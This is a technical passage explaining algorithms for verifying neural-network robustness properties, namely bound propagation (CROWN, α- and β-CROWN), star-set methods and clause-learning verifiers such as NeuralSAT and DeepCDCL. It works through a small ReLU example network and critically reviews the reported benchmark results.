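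CROWN's rule sets the lower line's α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. Since z3 lies between −0.5 and 2.5, the rule picks α = 1 for x3 and gives the bound of 1/6. An older method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. For x3 that slope is 5/6, which gives a better bound on x5 of 1/12. On two large image classifiers, however, the radii proved robust with CROWN's rule were on average 19% to 26% larger than with Fast-Lin's. Still, the x3 example shows that the line closest to the ReLU isn't always the best one for a given property, because the best slope depends on the rest of the network.

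### Tuning the slopes

Any α between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so a verifier can search for the best value. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2020) does this with gradient-based optimisation, which is also used to train neural networks. Here the network's weights stay fixed, and the optimiser adjusts one slope for each unstable neuron. This method is called α-CROWN.

In the example, the bound is 1 − 3α/2 for α up to 2/3, and α/2 − 1/3 for larger values. The bound is tightest at α = 2/3, where x2 drops out and leaves x5 ≤ (2/3)x1 − 2/3. The right-hand side has a maximum of 0, the same bound that the linear program with triangles gave in the first section. Xu and colleagues point out that, in general, the best slopes for given l and u give the same result as the linear program. α-CROWN can therefore prove x5 ≤ 0, but it can't prove x5 ≤ −0.25 without a split.

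α-CROWN can also improve on that linear program, because l and u for the later layers depend on the slopes in the earlier ones. The optimiser can adjust all of these slopes together, which narrows the triangles themselves, while a linear program takes the triangles as given. This makes no difference in the example, where the bounds on z3 and z4 are already exact.

### Adding the split constraints

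Suppose the verifier now splits on x4. If x4 is inactive, its value is 0 and x5 ≤ −αz3 − 1, which is at most −1 with α = 0. If x4 is active, it equals z4, and α = 1 gives x5 ≤ 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 3, which is at most −0.5. Both bounds are below −0.25, which proves the property.

These two bounds use only the fact that x4 has become linear. But a split also restricts the inputs, since x4 is inactive only where x1 + x2 ≤ 1. CROWN can't include this restriction, so it still takes the maximum over the whole box. That did no harm in the split on x4, but it does if the verifier splits on x3 instead. When x3 is inactive, its value is 0 and the bound becomes (x1 + x2)/3, with a maximum of 1 at (1, 2). At that point z3 is 1.5, so x3 is active and the point lies outside this subproblem. The new bound is worse than the 0 that the verifier had before the split.

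Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this by adding a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split neuron. In the subproblem where z3 ≤ 0, the term −βz3 is never negative, so adding it to an upper bound keeps the bound correct there:

x5 ≤ (x1 + x2)/3 − βz3 = (1/3 + β/2)x1 + (1/3 − β/2)x2 − β

At points outside the subproblem, such as (1, 2), the extra term is negative and lowers the bound. With β = 2/3, the maximum over the whole box falls from 1 to 0. In the other subproblem, where z3 ≥ 0, the verifier adds βz3 instead, and β = 1/3 lowers the bound from 1/6 to 0. Both subproblems remain unproved, so x4 is the better neuron to split on.

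In a deeper network, the β terms enter during the backward pass. Wang and colleagues describe the method for a lower bound on a function f that must not be negative, which for the example would be f = −0.25 − x5. Let A be the row of coefficients for the outputs of a ReLU layer, D the diagonal matrix of the slopes chosen for that layer, and W the layer's weights. CROWN computes the coefficients for the previous layer as A·D·W. β-CROWN computes (A·D + β·S)·W, where the diagonal matrix S contains −1 for each neuron that a split has made active, +1 for each one that a split has made inactive, and 0 for the rest. This small addition hardly changes the running time. Once the backward pass reaches the inputs, the verifier has the following optimisation problem:

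maximise, over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 and β ≥ 0, the minimum over all x in the input region of (a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c

Without splits, a and c are the coefficients and the constant of the CROWN bound. P and q collect the terms from the split constraints. For a box with centre x0 and radius ε, the inner minimum has a closed formula, (a + Pβ)·x0 − ε‖a + Pβ‖₁ + q·β + c, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values, so the optimiser only has to search over α and β. Every permitted choice of α and β gives a correct bound (apart from rounding errors), so the optimiser can stop at any time. Wang and colleagues use 20 gradient steps. With fixed l and u, the optimum equals that of the linear program with triangles and split constraints.

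β-CROWN can also optimise the slopes and multipliers behind each hidden neuron's own bounds in the same optimisation. With L layers of d neurons, this would require on the order of L²d² variables, so β-CROWN shares them among the neurons of a layer, which reduces the number to the order of L²d. Even so, Wang and colleagues found it too slow to recompute these bounds for every subproblem. They compute them once at the start and later update only the bounds of the neurons they split. This makes the bounds looser but lets the verifier check many more subproblems, which was worthwhile on most networks.

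### Why the multipliers make the search complete

A verifier that uses CROWN alone is incomplete even if it splits every unstable neuron. Suppose it reaches the pattern where x3 is inactive and x4 is active. No input has this pattern, but CROWN doesn't detect that and computes x5 = x1 + x2 − 2, whose maximum over the box is 1. The verifier can't prove the property for this subproblem, can't find a counterexample in it, and has no neuron left to split. Xu and colleagues noticed this problem and called a linear-programming solver in such cases to check whether the combination of splits was possible.

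β-CROWN doesn't need the extra solver. In this subproblem it can add −β3z3 + β4z4 to the bound. With β3 = 2 + 2t and β4 = t for any t ≥ 0, the result is x5 ≤ −2 − t, which falls without limit as t grows. Only an empty subproblem allows this. In practice, the verifier can discard the subproblem as soon as the bound drops below −0.25, which already happens at t = 0.

If a fully split subproblem does contain inputs, the network is linear there and no slopes are left to choose. The remaining problem in β is concave, so gradient ascent with a suitable step size converges to the exact optimum. Wang and colleagues prove that the search therefore always verifies the property or finds a counterexample, but add that in most real cases the verifier finishes or runs out of time long before it has split every neuron. Their algorithm also stops if the list of open subproblems exceeds the available memory.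 The proof covers only piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU, because a smooth function like the sigmoid never becomes exactly linear, however often the verifier splits its input range.

### Choosing the neuron to split

The verifier can combine these bounds with any rule for choosing which neuron to split. Wang and colleagues tested two rules, including BaBSR, from *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. BaBSR scores each unstable neuron with a quick estimate of how much splitting it would improve the bound. The verifier then splits the neuron with the highest score.

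Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses the BaBSR scores only to select a few candidates. It tries a split on each one, computes the resulting bounds with bound propagation and keeps the split that improves them most. In the example, splitting on x3 leaves the bound at 0 and splitting on x4 lowers it to −0.5, so FSB would choose x4 if it tried both. The lookahead method for Marabou in the previous section also simulates splits, but it counts how many other neurons become stable.

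The table shows averages over 100 robustness properties on each of two small convolutional networks, whose neurons process small patches of an image. The networks classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set. Each property had a time limit of one hour.

| Method | Base network: time | Branches | Timeouts | Deep network: time | Branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% | 2,751 s | 401 | 39% |
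| Xu and colleagues (no β) | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% | 106 s | 2,455 | 1% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% | 6.1 s | 205 | 0% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% | 5.7 s | 41 | 0% |

On the Base network, FSB cut the number of branches by more than half compared with BaBSR and nearly halved the time. On the Deep network, it needed a fifth of the branches but took almost as long, partly because its trial splits take time. The effect of β is clearest on the Deep network, where the number of branches fell from 2,455 to 205 with a similar branching rule. The number rose on the Base network, but these averages include runs that timed out, and a faster verifier gets through more branches in an hour. The first two rows contain figures reported by other researchers, so some of the differences in time may come from different hardware.

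A verifier must also decide which open subproblem to work on next. The order matters little if the property is true, because the verifier has to close every subproblem anyway, but a good order can lead to a counterexample much sooner if the property is false. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues developed Oliva, which prioritizes subproblems that result from many splits and whose bounds violate the property most. It was up to 25 times as fast as existing approaches on digit classifiers and up to 80 times as fast on CIFAR-10 networks, with the greatest gains on false properties. One version sometimes picks less promising subproblems at random, especially early on, in case the ranking is misleading.

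### Thousands of subproblems at once

The table also shows that bound propagation is much faster than linear programming. With the same branching rule on the Base network, the linear-programming verifier processed about 0.4 branches per second and β-CROWN about 2,250. Linear-programming solvers are hard to run in parallel on a GPU. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly, and one multiplication can process many subproblems at once.

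β-CROWN keeps a list of unproved subproblems. In each round, it takes a batch from the list, chooses a neuron for each one and splits them all. It then optimises the slopes and multipliers for all the new subproblems together, discards those that it has proved and puts the rest back on the list. For each subproblem, it also runs the real network on the input where the linear bound is worst. If the property fails there, β-CROWN has found a counterexample and stops.

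Wang and colleagues used batches of up to 4,096 subproblems for the smaller networks on a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. For the two largest CIFAR-10 networks, they used batches of only 10 and 8, so the advantage of batching shrinks as the network grows.

This speed can compensate for the weakness of each bound. In one test on a digit classifier trained to resist attacks, CROWN without splitting proved robustness for 1% of the test images. A method based on semidefinite programming, which uses a tighter relaxation, reached 43.4% but took more than 20 hours per image. PRIMA, which relaxes several neurons jointly, reached 44.5% in about two minutes per image. β-CROWN reached 70.5% in 21 seconds per image. The maximum was 76.5%, because the network misclassified the other images or an attack had already succeeded on them. β-CROWN left a larger share of images undecided on a larger CIFAR-10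 network, where it proved 46.5% and the maximum was 65%. MN-BaB, a verifier from ETH Zurich, adds joint constraints on several neurons to GPU-based branch and bound.

### When a mixed-integer solver helps

α,β-CROWN still uses a conventional solver in some cases. For smaller networks it can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, as its developers explain in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It first uses α-CROWN to compute tight bounds on the hidden neurons. Tighter bounds narrow the relaxation from which the solver starts, and each neuron that turns out to be stable removes a 0-or-1 variable.

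For fully connected digit classifiers with 100 or 200 neurons per layer, Wang and colleagues also used the mixed-integer solver Gurobi to compute the hidden neurons' bounds. This took 80% of the allotted time, and they then ran β-CROWN with these bounds. They found the tighter bounds helpful for such small networks but considered the approach impractical for larger ones. Later versions of α,β-CROWN also add learned cutting planes, extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation.

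### Clip-and-Verify

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) makes further use of the linear inequalities that α,β-CROWN already computes. They let the verifier identify parts of the input region where the property is already proved or that lie outside the current subproblem. The verifier removes these parts and tightens the hidden neurons' bounds over the rest. A specialized GPU procedure does this without an external solver.

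In the example, the inequality x5 ≤ (2/3)x1 − 2/3 proves x5 ≤ −0.25 only where x1 is at most 0.625. A counterexample would need x1 between 0.625 and 1, so the verifier can discard more than 80% of the input region. On the remaining part, the lower bound of z4 rises from −4 to −2.375. The upper line for x4 becomes tighter, and the best slope for x3 now gives x5 ≤ −0.37, which proves the property without a split. Planet also proved it without splitting, but it had to solve a linear program for every bound.

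Clipping can also make the unhelpful split on x3 useful. If x3 is inactive, x2 can be at most x1 − 2, which shrinks the box to 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −2 ≤ x2 ≤ −1. Then z4 is at most −1, so x4 is inactive too and x5 is −1. β-CROWN could only reach a bound of 0 here because it still used the old bounds on z4.

The α,β-CROWN team reports (Kaulen et al.) that clipping reduced both problem size and running time by more than 50% on a group of tasks involving neural Lyapunov functions, which researchers use to prove that a controlled system settles into a stable state. The reduction may be smaller for image classifiers, where hundreds of inputs can vary and a single inequality often does little to constrain any one of them.

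### nnenum and star sets

nnenum represents the possible values of a layer as a star set. A star set consists of a centre point, a list of direction vectors and a system of linear inequalities. It contains every point that one can reach by starting at the centre and adding multiples of the vectors, provided that the multiples satisfy the inequalities. In the example, the sums inside the two ReLUs form the star set

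(z3, z4) = (1, −1) + x1·(−0.5, 1) + x2·(0.5, 1), with −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −2 ≤ x2 ≤ 2.

The multiples here are the network's inputs. Passing a star set through a layer's weights is exact and easy, because only the centre and the vectors change. At each ReLU, the verifier solves two linear programs to find the range of the neuron's input. If the neuron is stable, the verifier keeps one set. If the neuron is unstable, the verifier can split the set into two, one for each state. It adds the inequality for that state to each part, and in the inactive part it also sets the neuron's output to 0.

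In the example, z3 can be positive or negative, so the set splits in two. In the part where x3 is inactive, z4 is at most −1, which makes x4 inactive without another split. In the other part, z4 can still have either sign, so that part splits again. The result is three star sets, one for each activation pattern that can occur. The fourth pattern, which CROWN could not rule out, never appears. The largest values of x5 in the three sets are −0.5, −1 and −1, which proves the property. If one of the sets had contained a violation, solving the linear program would have given the values of x1 and x2 that cause it, which would have been a real counterexample.

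The number of sets in this exact method can grow exponentially, so nnenum combines it with several levels of over-approximation. The simplest level uses zonotopes, which here bound each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. A more precise level uses star sets with triangles, which need one extra variable for each unstable neuron but no split. In the example, the upper bound on x5 is 1/12 with zonotopes, 0 with triangles and −0.5 with exact splitting. A verifier that tries the faster levels first could prove x5 ≤ 0.1 with zonotopes and x5 ≤ 0 with triangles, and would have to split only to prove x5 ≤ −0.25.

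nnenum solves its linear programs with GLPK, the solver that Planet uses, or with Gurobi. According to its developers in Kaulen and colleagues, it has also gained preliminary support for linear bounds like those of CROWN. It runs on processor cores without a GPU. After a split, the two sets have nothing to do with each other, so different cores can work on them. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, uses star sets in a similar way. It first looks for counterexamples in simulations, then tries increasingly precise over-approximations, and uses the exact method last. If a property is false, its exact method can return the complete set of inputs that violate it.

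### Why few inputs favour exact splitting

One reason exact star sets suit networks with few inputs is that their linear programs have few variables. Each program has only as many variables as the network has inputs, however many neurons there are. For the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs, that is five variables. A linear program that uses triangle relaxations needs additional variables for the unstable neurons.

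The second reason is that having few inputs limits how many activation patterns can occur. Each first-layer neuron divides the input space along a flat boundary. With two inputs, the boundaries are lines, and 50 lines create at most 1,276 regions, far fewer than the 2^50 (about 10^15) conceivable patterns. With five inputs, the 50 neurons in the first layer of an ACAS Xu network create at most about 2.4 million regions. Later layers can divide each region further, but a small input region usually crosses only a fraction of the boundaries. This limit disappears once there are as many inputs as neurons in the layer, because then all 2^50 patterns can occur. An image with hundreds of variable pixels is well past that point. Only inputs that can vary count, so a large image in which only a few pixels may change is still a low-dimensional problem.

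The exact method is also at a disadvantage on large networks because it has to process neurons layer by layer, since the sets for each layer depend on the splits in earlier layers. In the example, it reached x3 before x4 and produced three sets, while β-CROWN needed only two subproblems because it could start with x4. In a wide network, β-CROWN can split the most useful neuron in any layer and leave thousands of others unsplit.

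PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, mainly uses zonotopes. It splits the inputs on smaller problems and the neurons, with GPU support, on larger ReLU networks.

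## How NeuralSAT combines clause learning with over-approximation

When NeuralSAT proves a subproblem, it records in a conflict clause the neuron states that made the proof possible, whereas β-CROWN drops the subproblem from its list and keeps no record of those states. NeuralSAT runs the Boolean search of an SMT solver, with clause learning and restarts, but its theory solver uses the same kind of linear bounds as α,β-CROWN. Duong and colleagues chose this design because they believed Planet and Reluplex had given up the techniques that let SMT solvers handle large problems.

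### One round of the search

NeuralSAT gives each hidden neuron i a Boolean variable vi, which is true if the neuron is active. The initial formula contains only clauses that are always true, such as v3 ∨ ¬v3 ("neuron 3 is active or inactive"), so only the theory solver has information specific to the network. The formula begins to rule out combinations of neuron states as the search adds conflict clauses.

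Each round begins with unit propagation. NeuralSAT looks for a clause in which one literal (a variable or its negation) has no value yet and all the others are false, then sets the remaining literal to true because the clause requires it. For example, if a is false, the clause a ∨ b forces b to be true. NeuralSAT repeats this step until it can infer nothing more, and stores each inference and the clause behind it in an implication graph.

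The theory solver then checks the current states, first by building a linear program from them, the input region and the negated property. This program omits undecided ReLUs, whereas Planet includes their triangles. If the program has no solution, the solver has found a conflict. If it has a solution and every neuron has a state, that solution is a real counterexample and the result is SAT. If it has a solution but some neurons are undecided, the solver uses the linear program to narrow the range of each input, then propagates linear bounds from the smaller box through the network. If the output bounds exclude the negated property, the solver has also found a conflict.

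The same pass produces bounds for the hidden neurons. The theory solver marks an undecided neuron as active if its lower bound is above 0 and as inactive if its upper bound is at most 0. SMT researchers consider it inefficient to check every undecided variable this way, but NeuralSAT needs the bounds anyway. Duong and colleagues measured an average overhead of about 4%, with some large image classifiers as outliers.

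NeuralSAT guesses only after that. It chooses a neuron with filtered smart branching, which β-CROWN also uses, and picks one of its two states at random. Each guess raises the decision level by one, and an inferred state gets the level at which the solver inferred it. After a conflict, NeuralSAT learns a clause and withdraws one or more guesses. If the conflict occurs at level 0, there are no guesses left to withdraw, so the result is UNSAT.

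### The running example

Duong and colleagues trace a four-round run of NeuralSAT that proves x5 ≤ 0 for the example network. The same rounds also prove x5 ≤ −0.25.

| Round | States at the start | Theory solver | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | x5 ≤ 1, which is too loose | guess at level 1: x4 is inactive |
| 2 | x4 inactive | x5 ≤ −1, a conflict | learn the clause v4, return to level 0 |
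| 3 | x4 active, by unit propagation | z3 ≥ 0.5 and x5 ≤ 0.5 | infer that x3 is active |
| 4 | x3 and x4 active | the linear program has no solution | conflict at level 0: UNSAT |

As in the DPLL(T) search in the first section, an active x4 forces x2 above 0, which makes x3 active, and x5 is then too low for a counterexample.

The output bounds of 1 and 0.5 in the table come from interval arithmetic. With linear bounds, round 3 would already give x5 ≤ −0.5 and end the search, because both neurons are linear on the narrowed input range. CROWN alone can't use the condition x1 + x2 > 1, but NeuralSAT's linear program turns part of it into a tighter range for x2. Clip-and-Verify later achieved a similar effect on the GPU without a linear program.

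The learned clause contributes little here, because any branch-and-bound verifier would also move on to the case where x4 is active after closing the case where it is inactive.

### Deriving a clause from a conflict

Clause learning can do more when several clauses interact. Duong and colleagues illustrate this with four clauses:

- c1: ¬v1 ∨ v2
- c2: ¬v1 ∨ v3 ∨ v5
- c3: ¬v2 ∨ v4
- c4: ¬v3 ∨ ¬v4

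Suppose v5 became false at level 3, and the solver has just guessed at level 6 that v1 is true. Clause c1 now forces v2 to be true, and c3 then forces v4 to be true. Because v1 is true and v5 is false, c2 forces v3 to be true. But c4 doesn't allow v3 and v4 to be true together, so the solver has a conflict.

NeuralSAT finds the cause of a conflict by working backwards through the implication graph. It starts with the violated clause and repeatedly combines it with the clause that forced its most recently assigned literal. It combines clauses by resolution. If one clause contains a variable and another contains its negation, at least one of the remaining literals in the two clauses must be true.

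1. The violated clause is ¬v3 ∨ ¬v4. The solver set v3 last, because of c2. Resolving the two on v3 gives ¬v4 ∨ ¬v1 ∨ v5.
2. The most recent variable is now v4, which c3 forced. Resolving on v4 gives ¬v2 ∨ ¬v1 ∨ v5.
3. The most recent variable is now v2, which c1 forced. Resolving on v2 gives ¬v1 ∨ v5.

The resulting clause, ¬v1 ∨ v5, rules out neuron 1 being active while neuron 5 is inactive. The preprint prints it in one place as v1 ∨ v5, which is a misprint because the resolution steps keep the negation on v1.

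NeuralSAT stops here because only one literal in the clause, ¬v1, belongs to the current level. It then returns to level 3, the second-highest level in the clause, and undoes everything it decided or inferred after that level. The guesses at levels 4 and 5 did not contribute to the conflict, so the solver doesn't try their alternatives first. At level 3, v5 is still false, so the new clause immediately forces v1 to be false.

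Like NeuralSAT, Reluplex can jump back over irrelevant splits, but it does not keep a clause afterwards. NeuralSAT keeps the clause ¬v1 ∨ v5 and can apply it anywhere in the rest of the search.

### How much a clause rules out

Duong and colleagues argue that the benefit of clause learning grows with network size. In a problem with n variables, a clause with c literals blocks the 2^(n−c) assignments that make all its literals false, since the other n − c variables can take any values. Their largest network has n = 62,464, and the learned clauses had 16 literals on average, so a clause of average length blocks 2^62,448 assignments.

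The formula is correct, but the number is a poor measure of how much work clause learning saves. A clause with 16 literals blocks one in 65,536 of the network's 2^62,464 assignments, and this share is the same for a network of any size. A branch-and-bound verifier without clauses removes the same number when it closes a subproblem after 16 splits. Most of the blocked assignments are also patterns that no input could produce. If 50,000 of the neurons were stable, at most one pattern in 2^50,000 would have been possible from the start.

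A clause saves work only if it excludes something the search would otherwise have had to examine, and that depends on how the solver obtains the clause. The four clauses in the conflict example were already in place, but in a real run they would have to come from earlier conflicts. The initial formula excludes no assignments, so the first conflicts must come from the theory solver. As Duong and colleagues describe it, the theory solver returns only true or false and does not identify the states responsible. NeuralSAT therefore has to treat the whole current assignment as the cause of the conflict. After it traces the inferred states back to the decisions behind them, the clause lists every decision on the path.

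Suppose NeuralSAT guesses that neurons 3, 8 and 12 are active, in that order, and its theory solver then finds a conflict. NeuralSAT learns the clause ¬v3 ∨ ¬v8 ∨ ¬v12, withdraws its last guess and infers that neuron 12 is inactive. Plain branch and bound would explore the same case next. The clause does not help elsewhere in this search tree either, because every other branch has at least one of the three neurons inactive and so already satisfies it.

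If neurons 8 and 12 caused the conflict by themselves, the shorter clause ¬v8 ∨ ¬v12 would also hold. It would apply even when neuron 3 is inactive, so the solver wouldn't have to refute the same combination again. Planet uses elastic filtering to find such shorter clauses. Duong and colleagues describe no comparable step in NeuralSAT, and mention small contradictory sets of clauses only as a future aid for debugging networks.

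The preprint's example of a smaller search tree depends on a short clause. The solver has guessed that neuron 1 is active and has reached the branch where neuron 2 is inactive. The clause v2 ∨ v3 then implies that neuron 3 is active, so the solver can skip the other case. This clause doesn't mention neuron 1, so it is shorter than the list of decisions. The average of 16 literals doesn't show how often learned clauses are shorter than the list of decisions, because the preprint doesn't report how many decisions were in force when NeuralSAT learned them.

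### Restarts

Even a clause that lists the whole path becomes useful after a restart. To restart, NeuralSAT withdraws all its guesses, keeps the learned clauses and searches again with a different order of neurons. Suppose the first run started with neurons 7 and 12 and learned ¬v7 ∨ ¬v12, while the second run starts with neuron 30. The search could now reach the combination of v7 and v12 both being true on each side of the split on neuron 30. The clause excludes it on both sides, and without the clause the solver would have to refute it twice.

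Long clauses are still less useful than short ones after a restart, because a clause with 16 literals leads to an inference only once 15 of them are false. The new order therefore has to differ from the old one but include many of the same neurons.

NeuralSAT restarts after exploring 300 branches or after 50 seconds. The experiments allowed at most three restarts, so they all happened within roughly the first 150 seconds, and the final run had the rest of the time. Duong and colleagues adapt the standard correctness proof for DPLL(T) to NeuralSAT. The search always ends because a finite set of neurons allows only finitely many clauses and the solver never learns the same clause twice. The proof doesn't cover restarts, but they can't make the search run forever if their number is limited.

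To measure the effect of restarts, Duong and colleagues built a set of 60 hard robustness problems. They created 42 networks by varying the architecture of a CIFAR-10 classifier with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and they discarded problems that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB could solve within 20 seconds. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, NeuralSAT solved 58 of the 60 with restarts and 38 without. Restarts reduced the median number of rounds by 11% and the median number of decisions by 9%. On the ten problems that NeuralSAT solved fastest, restarts only added time.

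Duong and colleagues present this as evidence for combining clause learning with restarts. However, both versions learned clauses, so the experiment measures only what restarts add. The later runs may have benefited from the learned clauses, a better order of splits, or both. All 60 properties are true, so the solver had to close every branch, and the order of splits can greatly change the number of branches. Duong and colleagues expect restarts to help little without learned clauses. They could have tested this with a third version that restarts but discards its clauses.

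### VeriStable: settling neuron states before guessing

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends NeuralSAT into a verifier called VeriStable. Its main addition is neuron stabilisation, which uses more computation to try to find stable neurons during the search. Bound propagation often leaves a neuron's state undecided only because the bounds are loose, and a tighter calculation may show that only one state is possible.

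VeriStable performs this calculation with the mixed-integer encoding from the first section. Encoding a whole verification problem this way is practical only for small networks, but VeriStable fills in the states it has already fixed, which leaves far fewer 0-or-1 variables. It also uses the encoding only to tighten bounds, so if the solver doesn't finish, the search continues with the old ones.

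Since a large network can have thousands of undecided neurons, VeriStable tries at most 64 at a time and prioritizes those with a bound close to 0. For each neuron, it first tightens whichever bound is closer to 0. If this bound reaches 0, the neuron is stable and the solver can skip the other bound.

In a small example from the VeriStable paper, bound propagation places a neuron's input between −0.16 and 0.9. The solver raises the lower bound to 0, so the neuron is active. The property requires the first output to exceed the second, and VeriStable proves it once the first output's lower bound minus the second's upper bound is positive. Stabilising the neuron raises this difference from −0.1663 to −0.0942, which is still negative, so VeriStable splits on another neuron. The difference is 0.0001 when that neuron is inactive, which proves the property in that case, but the active case requires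 further splits.

Earlier methods increased the number of stable neurons by changing the training or replacing some ReLUs with linear functions, so they verified a different network. VeriStable leaves the network unchanged, and its stable neurons depend on the current guesses, so a neuron can be stable in one branch and unstable in another. The effect is similar to unit propagation but doesn't require learned clauses.

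### Searching many branches in parallel

VeriStable also replaces backtracking with a parallel search like β-CROWN's, in batches of up to 4,000 subproblems. It keeps both cases of a split on the list of open subproblems, so it never has to go back and try the alternative. After each batch, it gathers the clauses from all the conflicts and uses them in the next batch.

Duong and colleagues regard faster clause sharing as one advantage of this parallel search. But sharing a clause that lists every decision on its path doesn't help the other open subproblems. Each of them differs from that path in the state of at least one neuron that the solver has split on, so the clause is already true there. It becomes useful only after a restart, which VeriStable performs once it has processed a certain number of subproblems or too many are still open.

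The next table shows how the three techniques affected the results on 51 robustness problems for digit classifiers, with a limit of 900 seconds per problem. The average times include the problems that reached the limit.

| Version | Solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 s |
| Stabilisation | 6 | 833 s |
| Parallel search | 14 | 713 s |
| Parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 s |
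| Parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 s |
| All three | 48 | 330 s |

With stabilisation, the sequential search solved only two more problems, but the parallel search solved 24 more. Duong and colleagues explain that fewer splits make the tree narrower, so a batch covers a larger part of it. On average, stabilisation fixed only a small share of the neurons, but it worked best early in the search, where each fixed neuron prevents the most later splits. Restarts added three solved problems to the parallel search without stabilisation and ten with it. They also slowed the solver on the 23 easiest problems, because it had to repeat some work.

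VeriStable thus solved twelve times as many problems as NeuralSAT, but that ratio depends on how the problems were chosen. Duong and colleagues began with 608 combinations of network and property and removed those that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB could solve within 200 seconds. That left 90, and they excluded another 39 that no verifier, including VeriStable, had solved. VeriStable solved 48 of the 90 hard problems. The baseline was also weak. NeuralSAT's project page describes it as the tool without any optimisation, which suggests that it lacked even the original restarts. As in the earlier experiment, Duong and colleagues did not test a version with clause learning switched off.

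### The 2025 version of the tool

NeuralSAT later incorporated these changes and came second in VNN-COMP 2024. *NeuralSAT* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, CAV 2025) describes the tool as a branch-and-bound verifier built on DPLL(T). This description fits the design, which adds clause learning, unit propagation and restarts to a parallel search like β-CROWN's.

NeuralSAT first looks for a counterexample with two quick attacks, one based on sampling and the other on gradients. If both fail, it chooses a method to suit the network and, like Marabou, splits the input region only if the network has few inputs. Input splitting makes clauses harder to reuse, because a clause from one part of the region may not be valid in another, where different inputs may produce the combination of states it forbids.

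The 2025 version of NeuralSAT now passes small, fully connected ReLU networks to a mixed-integer solver before it starts the DPLL(T) search. It also saves memory on networks with many outputs. To prove robustness for a classifier with 100 classes, a verifier has to compare the correct class with 99 others. NeuralSAT now processes several of these comparisons at once, using looser bounds that need much less memory.

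Duong and colleagues compared this version with the previous one on the VNN-COMP 2024 problems, with a limit of 500 seconds each. The number of solved problems rose from 2,174 to 2,277. Almost all of this improvement came from changes unrelated to clause learning. Of the 103 additional problems, 61 involve image classifiers with 100 or more classes, where Duong and colleagues credit the new treatment of outputs, and 41 involve small language classifiers, where they credit the mixed-integer solver.

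The modular design makes such additions easy. Stabilisation takes fewer than 100 lines of code, and the rules for decisions and restarts take fewer than 50. Supporting a new type of layer mainly requires supplying bounds for it, as the developers did for the exponential and reciprocal layers in VNN-COMP 2024. In later work from the project, *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for verifying a large network in parts, and *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer) describes work on checkable proofs for UNSAT verdicts.

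Duong and colleagues plan to connect the choice of neurons more closely to the learned clauses. Filtered smart branching considers only how much a split improves the bounds. Many SAT solvers instead prefer variables that appeared in recent conflicts, and Duong and colleagues are exploring one such rule, variable move-to-front. It would return the search to neurons that already appear in clauses, where unit propagation is more likely to determine their states without a split.

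## Learned conflicts and cuts in other verifiers

Researchers have added forms of clause learning to Marabou and α,β-CROWN, which both began without it. The additions to Marabou store conflicts as clauses for a SAT solver. α,β-CROWN turns conflicts into linear inequalities, which can also tighten its bounds. In both verifiers, a short conflict is much more useful than a long one, but finding it takes time away from the search.

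### DeepCDCL: shortening conflicts on separate threads

*DeepCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) combines Marabou with Z3, which serves as the SAT solver. CDCL, or conflict-driven clause learning, is SAT search with learned clauses. When Marabou refutes a combination of neuron states, DeepCDCL uses elastic filtering, as Planet does, to look for a shorter conflict. Each filtering step solves another linear program, and Liu and colleagues found that this often took significant time.

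DeepCDCL therefore runs the filtering in parallel with the search, so the search never waits for a clause. Its solver threads put refuted combinations into a shared pool. Analyser threads shorten them and put the resulting clauses into a second pool, and each solver thread fetches the new clauses at the start of its next step. To keep up, the analysers process only the latest refuted combination. They also check first that the linear program is infeasible with all the states in force, because otherwise the filtering can't succeed.

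Short conflicts can make the search tree much smaller. On a robustness query for a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons, Marabou visited 179 nodes of the search tree and DeepCDCL visited 17. DeepCDCL first learned that neuron a can't be active, and then that b can't be active while a is inactive. Together these mean that both neurons are inactive everywhere. With b inactive, Marabou's bounds showed that a third neuron, c, must be inactive too. The last conflict ruled out a and c both being inactive, which proved the property. Each of these conflicts involves only one or two neurons.

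Liu and colleagues also tested DeepCDCL on 180 ACAS Xu queries and on 470 robustness queries for seven digit classifiers. DeepCDCL and Marabou each had 20 threads, and DeepCDCL used half of its threads for the analysis. DeepCDCL proved 47 more properties than Marabou, apparently on ACAS Xu, and 4 more on the digit classifiers, but it found counterexamples for 6 fewer digit queries. Once a DeepCDCL thread enters a part of the tree without counterexamples, it stays there until it has closed that part, while Marabou's threads spread over a wider area. Besides learning, DeepCDCL's gains also come from a slimmed-down version of Marabou's data structures and from splitting the input region a limited number of times, which suits ACAS Xu.

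### Reading a conflict off an infeasibility proof

*Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) shows how to obtain short conflicts without solving further linear programs. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of the equations contradicts the bounds on the variables. This is a version of the Farkas lemma, and a linear-programming solver can produce the weights as it runs. Marabou could already store these weights as evidence for an UNSAT verdict. Isac and colleagues use them to find which bounds, and therefore which neuron states, the contradiction depends on.

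Suppose that in the running example the solver has guessed that x3 is active and x4 is inactive. A counterexample to x5 ≤ −0.25 needs x5 above −0.25. A single equation is enough for the contradiction:

x5 + x3 − x4 + 1 = 0

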